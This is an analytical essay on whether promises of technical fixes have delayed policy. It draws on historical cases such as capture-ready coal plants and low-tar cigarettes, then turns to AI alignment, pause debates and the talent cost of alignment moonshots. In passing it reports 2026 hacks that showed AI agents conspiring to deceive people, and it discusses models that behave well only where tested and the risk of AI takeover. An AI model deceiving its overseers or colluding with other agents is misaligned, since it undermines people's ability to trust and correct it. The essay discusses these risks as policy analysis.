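Carbon capture projects still take up less than 0.2 per cent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *Does the world need ‘carbon capture and storage’ to reach net-zero?*

McLaren (2020), in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, explains how computer models made such promises attractive. The models looked for the cheapest way to reach a target, and they discounted the future, which means counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. Suppose it costs $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions today and will cost $200 to remove a tonne in 30 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the later cost counts as

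200 / 1.05³⁰ ≈ 46

or $46, so the model prefers to wait, even though removal costs twice as much. The sum makes no allowance for the chance that the technology never arrives. Meanwhile emissions kept rising, until most models could no longer reach the target without the technology. Planners had adopted it to save money and now could not do without it.

McLaren and Markusson call these "technologies of prevarication", but they don't accuse the scientists of bad faith. People may have made each promise sincerely and noticed the delay only in hindsight. McLaren and Markusson's history shows how people kept making new promises as old ones disappointed, and how those promises got into the calculations officials rely on, but we can't tell from it how much faster governments would have cut emissions without them. Cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular throughout the period, which might have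 been enough to delay the cuts anyway.

The national examples come mainly from Britain, and McLaren and Markusson say that the patterns are not tightly correlated. They also think that targets, models, politics and promises all shaped one another, which is plausible but makes the effect of the promises almost impossible to isolate. Their account hardly mentions solar power, which became much cheaper over the same decades.

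### Coal plants with room for carbon capture

Permits for new power stations are better evidence, because they show a promise being used in a particular decision. Markusson and Haszeldine (2010) report in *'Capture ready' regulation of fossil fuel power plants* that the British government licensed fossil-fuel plants as "capture ready" for a few years before it defined the term. At a minimum, the owner had to leave space on the site for carbon-capture equipment. Because this didn't guarantee that anyone would install it, Markusson and Haszeldine concluded that the policy had been over-promised.

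In 2004 the Dutch government feared electricity shortages and asked companies to build coal plants, according to *CCS*, a dissertation chapter from Erasmus University Rotterdam. Two of the resulting plants, near Rotterdam, had concrete plans to start capturing carbon in 2013. *Different This Time?* (2021), a review of Dutch carbon capture, reports that capture readiness was a condition of the building permit for one of them, Maasvlakte 3. The plant started up in 2015 without capturing any carbon, and the companies behind the capture project abandoned it in 2017.

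The government had wanted the plants for other reasons, so it might have approved them anyway. The capture project was also a serious effort. MIT's *Project: ROAD* records that the European Union and the Dutch government awarded it €330 million towards an estimated cost of €1.2 billion. But companies had also counted on the price that European emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide. A capture project at a power station needed a price of €40 to €50, and the price fell from about €25 in 2008 to €5 in 2013.

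Capture failed because the carbon price collapsed. The permit required the plant's owner to be ready for capture but allowed the plant to run without it, so the failure harmed the climate more than the owner. Engineers are now building a carbon store for companies in the port of Rotterdam. S&P Global (2026) expects it to start operating in 2027, twelve years after the power station did.

### Cigarettes, plastic and missile defence

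As evidence grew in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, tobacco companies sold filters as protection, and the share of American cigarettes with a filter rose from 1.4 per cent in 1952 to over 40 per cent by the end of the decade. Later the companies reduced the tar and nicotine that a smoking machine recorded in the official federal test. But a smoker who wants nicotine can puff harder or light another cigarette. *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023) quotes the research director of Philip Morris, who observed in 1961 that people who switched to high-filtration cigarettes often smoked more of them to get the same dose. The test measured the machine's intake accurately but was misleading about people's, and a proof about a world model can similarly be correct yet fail to hold in the world.

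The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) drew on tobacco companies' internal papers. It concluded that low-tar cigarettes were part of a plan to keep and enlarge the industry's market, and that they had not significantly reduced disease. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, an appeals court upheld a finding that companies made misleading claims about low-tar cigarettes to reassure smokers and dissuade them from quitting. The hard choice was quitting, and the companies used their own promise of a technical fix to delay it. This case has the strongest evidence of intent of any here, but that evidence doesn't show how many people would otherwise have quit.

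Some people sincerely hoped for a safer cigarette. In 1966 the US Public Health Service judged that less tar and nicotine probably meant less harm (*Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*). Tobacco companies spent decades trying to develop a safe cigarette. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013), that work faded in the 1980s, partly because it had failed and partly because lawyers feared that a safer brand would expose the company to lawsuits over its other brands. So a company can have good reasons to promise a fix but not deliver it.

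When American towns and states began to consider banning plastic packaging in the late 1980s, the plastics industry's trade association promoted recycling as the solution. In 1988 it introduced the numbered triangle of arrows that still appears on plastic products. The number identifies the type of plastic, but many shoppers took the arrows to mean that the product would be recycled. Industry insiders had long been sceptical, and one said in a 1974 speech that there was serious doubt whether recycling plastic could ever pay. Larry Thomas, a former president of the association, told the broadcaster NPR in 2020 that people who think recycling is working will worry less about the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that Americans recycled about 9 per cent of their plastic in 2018.

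Plastics makers used the promise of recycling to resist limits on what they could sell. It is harder to say how much regulation they avoided that way, because plastic was cheap and shoppers liked it, so politicians might have left it alone even without that promise.

Missile defence was intended to solve a problem created by an earlier technical fix. Weinberg had credited the physicist Edward Teller, for his work on the hydrogen bomb, with the nearest thing to a technical solution to war. By the 1980s Teller was promoting defences against the missiles that carried such bombs. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to make nuclear missiles useless. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. Both governments' notes show that they got stuck on one condition. Gorbachev wanted the United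 States to confine its missile-defence tests to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The following spring, an American Physical Society panel concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could stop missiles.

Reagan promised a missile defense and pursued it, apparently in good faith. He offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, and compared having it to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas. Officials who distrusted arms control had their own reasons to support the program.

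It is unclear how much disarmament the dispute postponed. The two countries agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range weapons in 1991, and American generals and allies might have prevented abolition anyway. Reagan badly wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, so the promise had not made him complacent, but he would not accept a treaty that restricted the research.

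### Fixes that made hard choices easier

In 1970 the US Congress in effect promised a technical fix on the car industry's behalf. It ordered carmakers to cut two of the main pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent within about five years, although none had equipment ready that could do this. Companies faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car they sold over the limit. The carmakers protested that they couldn't meet the deadline, and they won several extensions. But from 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Because lead ruins the converters, oil companies also had to sell unleaded petrol.

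A promised substitute helped governments to regulate chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation began to look less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it publicly supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC production and now requires them to end it.

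The limits were easier to accept because substitutes seemed possible, and they also gave companies a reason to sell the new chemicals. Some of these chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down. Weinberg had warned about new problems of this sort, but this one was much smaller than losing the ozone layer.

These successes count against the view that technical fixes are always distractions. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, find that view throughout the history of American environmentalism. Some environmentalists reject fixes because they distract from social change, and others reject anything short of a green revolution because it helps to preserve the existing order. Wagner and Zizzamia compare them to economists who assume that people tend to make bad choices and so consider all welfare payments wasteful. Wagner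 and Zizzamia have a point, since an objection that applies equally to every technology can't help anyone identify the harmful ones.

Wagner and Zizzamia also describe "inverse moral hazards", in which a fix alarms people into doing more about the problem, as geoengineering did in some of the games. They research solar geoengineering, so they have some stake in this. Their history mostly covers attitudes, showing that environmentalists tend to distrust fixes but not how often that distrust was mistaken. Distrust would have been justified for capture-ready coal plants.

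### Conditions for delay

A promise seems most likely to delay policy when someone who gains from delay can exploit it, delivery is far off, the people who made it lose nothing if it fails, and others accept it as a substitute for the hard choice.

| Case | Who could gain from delay | When the fix was due | Cost of failure | Substitute for the hard choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-ready coal | Power companies | 2013 | Small, since the plant could still run | Yes, in the permit |
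| Low-tar cigarettes | Tobacco companies | At once | None for decades | Yes, for quitting |
| Plastics recycling | Plastics makers | No fixed date | None for decades | Yes, for bans |
| Missile defence | Opponents of arms control | After a decade or more of research | None | No, Reagan wanted both |
| Catalytic converters | Carmakers | 1975 | Fines for each car | No, the limits were already law |
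| CFC substitutes | Chemical companies | In about five years | Lost sales | No, limits came as well |

A distant delivery date makes it easier for a promised fix to delay hard choices, but low-tar cigarettes did their damage without one. The last two columns separate harmful promises from useful ones better than the delivery date does. Carmakers wanted delay as much as plastics makers did, but once Congress had set the limits, a vague promise of cleaner engines would have done little to help them. Missile defence fits the pattern least well because it could obstruct disarmament without anyone treating it as a substitute.

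Six cases can suggest such a pattern but not prove it, and anyone looking for examples will find the failures first. Johnston notes that historians have studied cases they labelled technological fixes after the event, and quotes one of those historians, Thomas Hughes, who concluded that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". People soon stop thinking of a successful fix, such as the catalytic converter, as a fix at all.

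If people remember the fixes that delayed policy better than the ones that didn't, the record will overstate how often fixes cause delay. Suppose inventors promise 100 fixes and 20 of them delay policy. If people remember 16 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, two-thirds of the fixes they remember will have caused delay, although only a fifth of all fixes did. Weinberg's list has the opposite bias, because he was looking for successes.

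### How moonshots compare

Alignment moonshots meet two of the four conditions fairly clearly. First, delivery is distant. The first human brain emulation is probably decades away, and nobody can say when a proof that would cover AGI will arrive, if it ever does. Second, the people making the promises would lose little if the projects failed. A researcher might lose a grant or some reputation but wouldn't be fined.

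The other two conditions are more doubtful. AI companies would gain from weaker rules, but moonshots are a poor excuse for companies whose products don't depend on them. Officials might still accept a moonshot as a substitute for regulation, as they accepted capture readiness. They could license a "proof-ready" AI system on the understanding that its developer would add a safety proof later. The Dutch permit suggests that such a licence would need a date by which the developer must supply the proof or withdraw the system.

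Tegmark's proposal to outlaw AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds is closer to the car-emission law of 1970, since companies would bear the burden if the required technology didn't arrive. But engineers had been experimenting with catalytic converters for years before Congress acted, and nobody has yet produced a safety bound for anything like AGI. Congress also postponed its deadlines several times, which led to a few more years of smog. A government that relaxed its requirements for AGI would be risking much more.

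The dispute at Reykjavik suggests that a promised technical fix can obstruct a treaty even if it gives no one false reassurance. Provable safety depends on capable AI to write the proofs and help build the world models. A treaty that halted AI development could halt this research too, and supporters of the research might oppose the treaty for that reason, as Reagan opposed the deal he was offered. Brain emulation would conflict less with such a treaty, because much of the work is microscopy. Negotiators could reduce the risk by deciding early which AI systems would stay available to safety researchers during a pause.

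## Have future alignment solutions held back AI regulation or a pause?

A promised alignment solution has delayed AI policy only if someone involved in the decision cited it, it changed the decision, and the other reasons would not have been enough by themselves. The solution might be a moonshot, further progress in mainstream alignment work, or an AI that does the alignment research itself. In the case of the Dutch coal plant, carbon capture meets the first condition, because the permit required the owner to be ready for it. But the government also feared electricity shortages, and that may well have been enough by itself.

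### The slowdown that Trump refused

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown, and President Trump had to respond. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) largely attributes the alarm that followed to Coxon's resignation.

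On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months AI might coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, for democratic governments to agree on safety standards, and for negotiations with China. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked for an exemption from competition law so that rivals could cooperate on safety. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement.

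Trump dismissed the idea the next day. He and others gave these reasons over the following days:

| Person | Reasons against a slowdown or new rules |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | The United States must stay ahead of China, the warnings are a hoax, and the government already has enough power over AI companies |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Amodei wants rules that would hold back newer rivals, and a worried company can slow down without anyone's permission |
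| Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | The risks are exaggerated |
| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives | Some guardrails are necessary, but losing the lead over China would threaten national security |

None of these reasons is that researchers will solve alignment later. The tools in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* were powers to regulate and prosecute companies, not technical solutions. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes the president's post saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

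The closest thing to a promise of a technical solution is in ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report that paraphrases Trump as saying that winning the race would help address the risks. He may have meant that American companies would develop safeguards, or only that dangerous AI is less worrying in American hands. Either way, he had other reasons for downplaying the need for checks. In June he had already signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

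The episode counts against the claim that the prospect of future alignment solutions delays policy. The people whose companies were supposed to produce a solution had just told the president that safety measures needed time to catch up, so if he had been waiting for one, this was an obvious time to say so. But he told Huang in a phone call at a conference that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world," and someone who believes that has no reason to wait for an alignment solution. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and a general impression that engineers have AI under control may make warnings easier to dismiss. There is no evidence that such an impression affected this decision, though, and competition with China would probably have been reason enough without it.

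### Would a pause damage alignment research?

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose cited alignment as a reason against a pause. Belrose argued that engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they have to test it and fix what goes wrong. A pause would have confined alignment researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers would have learned little more from it.

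Belrose was also optimistic about the methods. Most children grow up reasonably kind even though their parents can't see or edit their brains. Developers, by contrast, can read and change every number in a neural network, and training adjusts all those numbers in whatever direction improves the model's answers. If a model were secretly planning murder, Belrose expected training to make the plan less likely, because plotting wouldn't improve the ratings people give its answers.

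Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence of what a pause would do. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. MIRI, which led that work, has since admitted failure. Belrose said much the same of Stuart Russell's agenda, which studied how an AI could learn what people want while helping them. Belrose thought the theory may even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as that an advanced AI would single-mindedly maximise some fixed goal.

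The rest of Belrose's case depends much less on alignment research. If chips continued to double in value for money every two and a half years, then after a ten-year pause they would be

2^(10/2.5) = 16

times as good. Ending the pause suddenly could therefore cause a dangerous jump in what AI can do. Belrose also expected some countries to stay out, attracting the least careful researchers, and feared that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny.

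Readers mostly challenged the optimism about training. One argued that developers can neither predict nor choose a superintelligent system's goals. Belrose replied that the training data is full of human values and that developers can steer a model's behaviour very well during training, so the open question was whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Another reader doubted that anyone could check this, because training rewards planning and good planners may discover that power helps with almost any goal. Researchers, this reader added, couldn't reliably tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only where they have tested it. A more sympathetic reader argued that the hostility of most possible minds isn't enough reason to dismiss alignment, since most possible networks can't produce grammatical sentences either, but training finds the ones that can.

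Later events have supported the doubt about new situations. Garekar describes a series of hacks in 2026 that showed AI agents conspiring to deceive people. Researchers have had the stronger models Belrose wanted them to have, but in September OpenAI's chief scientist said no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Researchers may still have learned more than they would have during a pause. But the objection that a pause would limit them to weak models is less persuasive now, because a pause that began today would leave them with much better models than GPT-4.

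Belrose's argument passes the first test, but there is no sign that it changed any government's decision. Its points about chips, other countries and tyranny would be reasons against a pause even if alignment research were hopeless. Belrose said that a pause would make a solution harder to find. The usual charge of complacency is about a different claim, that a solution is coming and governments can relax.

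Belrose did not defend moonshots either, treating theory as what researchers fall back on when they have nothing to test. MIRI drew the opposite conclusion from its disappointment with theory. Writing for MIRI in *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and call for an aggressive policy response.

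### Staying ahead to buy time

The blogger Scott Alexander fears AI but opposes asking careful companies to stop on their own. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) compares two plans. Plan A is a global pause, preferably lasting decades, in which researchers could work on alignment or on making people more intelligent. Plan C applies if governments fail to agree on a pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead of the others as they could, then stop on the brink of superintelligence. They would use their lead to do alignment research with help from very advanced AI, and release the result just before a less careful rival overtook them.

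SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that careful companies must stop and their employees must resign, whatever their rivals do. He prefers Plan A, but he thinks SURA would sacrifice Plan C for a tiny improvement in the chances of a global pause, or none.

Part of the dispute is about quantities. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a global pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving with it and 40 per cent without it. The overall chance of survival is

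0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

If resignations raised the chance of a pause to 25 per cent but weakened the careful companies, so that the chance of survival without a pause fell to 38 per cent, the overall chance of survival would be 51 per cent. If the chance of survival without a pause fell to 35 per cent instead, the overall chance would be 49 per cent, and the resignations would have done harm.

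Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that much of humanity's hope may lie in Plan C. But he expects moderate versions of stopping and speaking out to help even without a global pause, and thinks resignations are obviously good at raising the alarm. The events of September partly support him. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but he may have planned to do so anyway, and the alarm did not persuade Trump.

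Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If no other company follows, it resumes the research. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would keep its researchers and might do some of the alignment work that Plan C postpones until the end. Alexander prefers that companies agree to pause together. Irving doubts that this is easier to arrange, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others would do.

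Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance. Both plans tell people who consider themselves the good side to build powerful AI as fast as possible. He appeals to a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company believes it is the careful one, they all race. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he wants governments and companies to pause together or, failing that, the careful companies to pause together. He accepts that even the careful companies might fail to do this.

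Plan C depends on a future alignment solution much more than Trump's argument does. A lead of a few months helps little unless the companies can make superintelligence safe in that time. Suppose the necessary research would take people two years. AI would have to make it four times as fast with a six-month lead, and twelve times as fast with a two-month lead. Anyone who thinks that impossible has much less reason to want the careful companies in the lead.

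Not all of Alexander's allies rely on such a late burst of research. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that the top companies need a lead so that they can take precautions, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks risky. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would be a reason not to stop now even if alignment research were going badly. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views.

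Alexander's argument could well influence a company deciding whether to stop, or an employee deciding whether to resign. He prefers a global pause, so he isn't arguing against regulation, but a company could quote his case for staying ahead and omit that preference. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use AI to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, as part of its Superalignment programme. Under both that promise and Plan C, AI would do most of the alignment research, and neither depends on proofs or brain scans.

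### Who was asking for a pause?

Hopes for alignment may also have delayed a pause less visibly, by occupying people who would otherwise have campaigned for one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace complained that AI safety researchers took on enormous technical problems enthusiastically but tended to dismiss slowing AI down as soon as somebody mentioned a difficulty. She wanted them to judge both approaches by the same standard.

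Alexander remembers the same period differently. He writes that until about 2023, people in AI safety mostly thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a world without one. They became more hopeful after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI. On his account, they neglected a pause because they despaired of politics, and would have done so even if alignment had looked harder. The two accounts are compatible, since despair about politics would have given people more reason to be enthusiastic about mathematics.

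In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai criticises people who now support a pause but haven't publicly admitted they were wrong before, because others may repeat their mistake. Dai also believes a long pause is probably necessary even without the danger of an AI takeover. It might take decades to learn whether AI systems can suffer, to prevent AI from concentrating power, or to protect people from persuasion by AI. If so, researchers who expected alignment to make a pause unnecessary overestimated what even successful alignment could achieve.

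This is better evidence for policy delay than anything Trump said. Moonshots are partly responsible, because theory like MIRI's made up much of the field's early work. But a campaign for a pause in 2018 would have had to persuade politicians who had never used a chatbot, so its absence probably changed little. A campaign in 2023 might have had a better chance if people had prepared for it.

*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) discusses the choice funders and researchers now face between alignment and slowing AI down. Substantial money and effort already go to both, so the choice is mainly about where to put the next researcher or the next million dollars. Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements privately and revised them until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points, which had not happened in their previous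 debate.

A simple calculation favours slowing down. If a researcher does an amount *x* of alignment work each year and advanced AI is *n* years away, the researcher will contribute *x* × *n*. If the same person instead delays AI by *m* years, and *p* people are doing alignment research, those people will together contribute an extra *x* × *m* × *p*. The delay is worth more when

*m* × *p* > *n*

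With 1,000 researchers and three years left, to invent some figures, *m* needs to be only 0.003 years, or about one day.

However, hardly any individual could count on delaying AI by even a day, and a thousand people working for an extra day may not discover what one gifted person would in three years. The formula also gives a delay no value if nobody uses the time, since *p* would then be zero. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) likewise treats progress on safety, the ability to judge how great the risk is, and the ability to hold back AI development as separate requirements for safe development. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

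### When a missing solution is a reason to stop

Supporters of AI restrictions have cited the lack of an alignment solution more openly than opponents have cited the prospect of one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A promise to finish alignment research later would not meet those conditions.

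Some staff at AI companies reason similarly, as OpenAI's chief scientist did in September. In July 2026, according to Stanciuc, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to build the means to pace development. In June 2026 the government banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get round the models' technical safeguards against hacking. It had to use export control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI.

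In these arguments, moonshots are mostly a way to use the time a pause would provide. A comment under *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* describes people who think no current alignment work is promising and want more time, if necessary enough for researchers with enhanced intelligence to take over. Alexander's Plan A also allows for intelligence enhancement, and the 2026 memo on brain emulation found that most of the technology's value would come under a moratorium. For these people, a long shot is a reason to want a pause, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

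False reassurance could still do damage later, when someone proposes ending the ban. A company might present a safety proof whose world model leaves out something important, and politicians tired of the ban might accept it. The Statement's demand for broad scientific consensus offers some protection if governments specify in advance who counts as a scientist and how many must agree.

Other people worry that a ban would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would frighten investors away, that restarting would be difficult, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says there is little danger of a permanent ban, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. A believable moonshot might make a ban easier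 to accept for those who disagree with her, by giving them some idea of how it could end, much as the prospect of substitutes helped governments limit CFCs.

### Applying the tests

| Case | Promised solution | Did it change a decision? | Were other reasons enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's refusal in September 2026 | None, apart from the vague hint that winning would help | No sign that it did | Yes, competition with China and disbelief in the danger |
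| Belrose's argument against a pause | Mainstream alignment work | No known decision | Probably, since most of the other objections stand without it |
| Alexander's case for Plan C | Alignment research with the help of advanced AI | Possibly, for companies and their employees | Probably not, as a short lead is worth little without it |
| AI safety researchers before 2023 | Technical alignment, including theory | It may have delayed campaigning | Perhaps, because a pause looked politically hopeless |

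No company, official or commentator in these disputes opposed regulation or a pause because an alignment moonshot would make it unnecessary. The hope that AI will align its successors is a more plausible obstacle, because it gives careful companies a reason to continue, but nobody has shown that any particular company would have stopped without it.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, under a president who does not believe the warnings about AI. A government that believed them but wanted development to continue would have much more reason to cite a promised alignment solution.

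## How much talent do moonshots take from other work?

A moonshot that never influences a government can still do harm by taking people away from more useful work. The opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative given up, depends on how many people work on moonshots and what else they would do.

### Counting people and money

Very few people work on moonshots that concern AI directly. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into research programmes and gives rough staff numbers for many of them, in full-time equivalents.

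| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | Arb Research's estimate for the whole programme |
| Mathematical theories of agents and their concepts | 5–23 | Three small programmes that Arb Research lists separately |
| Whole brain emulation | Under 500 people | Anyone working directly towards emulation |
| Improving AI models' behaviour through training | Over 500 | Mainly staff at AI companies |
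| All technical AI safety | About 600 | Staff of organisations known for such work in 2025 |
| AI policy, governance and advocacy | About 500 | Staff of think tanks, campaigns and some government bodies in 2025 |

The first two rows add up to between 15 and 123 people. They leave out agent foundations, the main programme on the theory of agents, because Arb Research gives no number for it. Organisations specialising in it had about eight researchers in 2025. The estimates are crude, since Arb Research spent about two hours on each programme. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also found that one entry listed three publications under titles an AI seemed to have made up.

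Totals for mainstream alignment work depend on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb Research's figure of over 500 includes the teams that train companies' models to behave well, which is also part of making a product people will buy. The total of 600 for all technical work includes only 85 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

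The number of people working on brain emulation is just as uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at under 500 worldwide and warn that it is hard to estimate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that everyone focused specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room, which suggests far fewer. The larger figure may include people who map or record brains mainly for other reasons.

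Moonshots also receive a small share of the money. Ammann's programme at ARIA has £59 million to spend over several years, whereas grantmakers give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety every year. One mainstream group, FAR.AI, raised over $30 million to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that basic neuroscience has received about $0.5 billion a year worldwide, but most of the scientists who received it were not trying to emulate brains.

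### What else could they do?

Fungibility is the degree to which a person or a sum of money can move from one kind of work to another without losing value. A strong machine-learning engineer who works on provable safety is highly fungible, because she could probably get a job testing or training language models. A category theorist, who studies the abstract structures that different branches of mathematics share, may have no comparable job to move to. A neuroscientist who uses machine learning to analyse brain recordings might do well in interpretability, but one whose expertise is in slicing and staining tissue would have to start again.

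ARIA has mostly hired people whose skills transfer less easily to other alignment work. Ammann's programme lists 22 projects on the mathematics of world models and specifications, and university researchers lead 16 of them. The researchers include logicians, category theorists and specialists in program verification, with project titles such as "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets". Without ARIA, most of them would probably be doing similar mathematics for another purpose. An exception is Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical theory of alignment also receives money from AI safety funders.

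The programme's turn towards cybersecurity may mean it takes more valuable talent from other work. It now wants teams that combine security engineering, formal proof and AI. AI companies also asked for security skills in nearly half of their vacancies on one large job board for high-impact careers. A security engineer who builds a verified firewall for ARIA could instead be protecting an AI company's models from theft. But the firewall is more likely to be useful soon than a theory of Petri nets, so the change may still be worth it.

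Mainstream alignment work has no general shortage of applicants. Its research fellowships should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Organisations lack managers, senior operations staff and experienced people who can supervise those graduates. In policy, they seem to want experienced political operators and people who understand both government and the technology. Some of these jobs also require a particular citizenship or residence in Washington or Brussels. A junior mathematician leaving a moonshot would be suited to few of these roles, though someone who had run a research group might fill an important one.

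### An invented example

Suppose 100 people leave moonshots. Without the moonshots, 30 of them would do other AI safety work, and because they are new to it, each would produce 60 per cent as much as a typical researcher. The rest would go back to mathematics or neuroscience, or leave research. The cost of having had them on moonshots is then

100 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 18

researcher-equivalents, meaning the output of 18 typical researchers, and not the 100 that a simple headcount suggests.

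That assumes there are jobs for all 30. The answer changes a great deal if the field is short of something else:

| Situation | Calculation | Gain in researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 find work without displacing anyone | 30 × 0.6 | 18 |
| Mentors are scarce, so only 10 of the 30 find places | 10 × 0.6 | 6 |
| Money is scarce, so each takes a job from someone who would have produced 50% | 30 × (0.6 − 0.5) | 3 |
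| Senior people are scarce, and 5 of the 30 can each supervise 4 extra juniors who produce 50% | 18 + 5 × 4 × 0.5 | 28 |
| The moonshots' money moves too, and pays for 70 other researchers who produce 80% | 18 + 70 × 0.8 | 74 |

The low figures look more realistic for junior researchers, because anyone who takes a place on a selective fellowship displaces an applicant who may be almost as good. The loss could be larger than a headcount suggests for senior researchers. The calculation leaves out the time they would spend supervising.

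The last row gives by far the largest gain, because money can hire people who already have the right skills. But it requires 70 suitable researchers who lack only a salary, and it is doubtful that so many exist when mentors are scarce. It also requires a funder willing to spend the money on mainstream work, which a private donor who cares about AI risk might be, but a government agency that had set the money aside for mathematics might not.

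All these figures are costs before any benefit. They leave out whatever the 100 people would have achieved on the moonshots.

### What happened at MIRI

MIRI's turn from technical research to policy and communication shows how people and money can move in practice. The institute had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which they expected would also be morally better than people. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013 and added a programme with much more engineering in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares judged the newer programme had largely failed.

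In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, for two main reasons (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had lost most of their remaining hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also found the public and politicians more receptive than they expected. For example, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a Senate forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI's leaders still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan they knew of.

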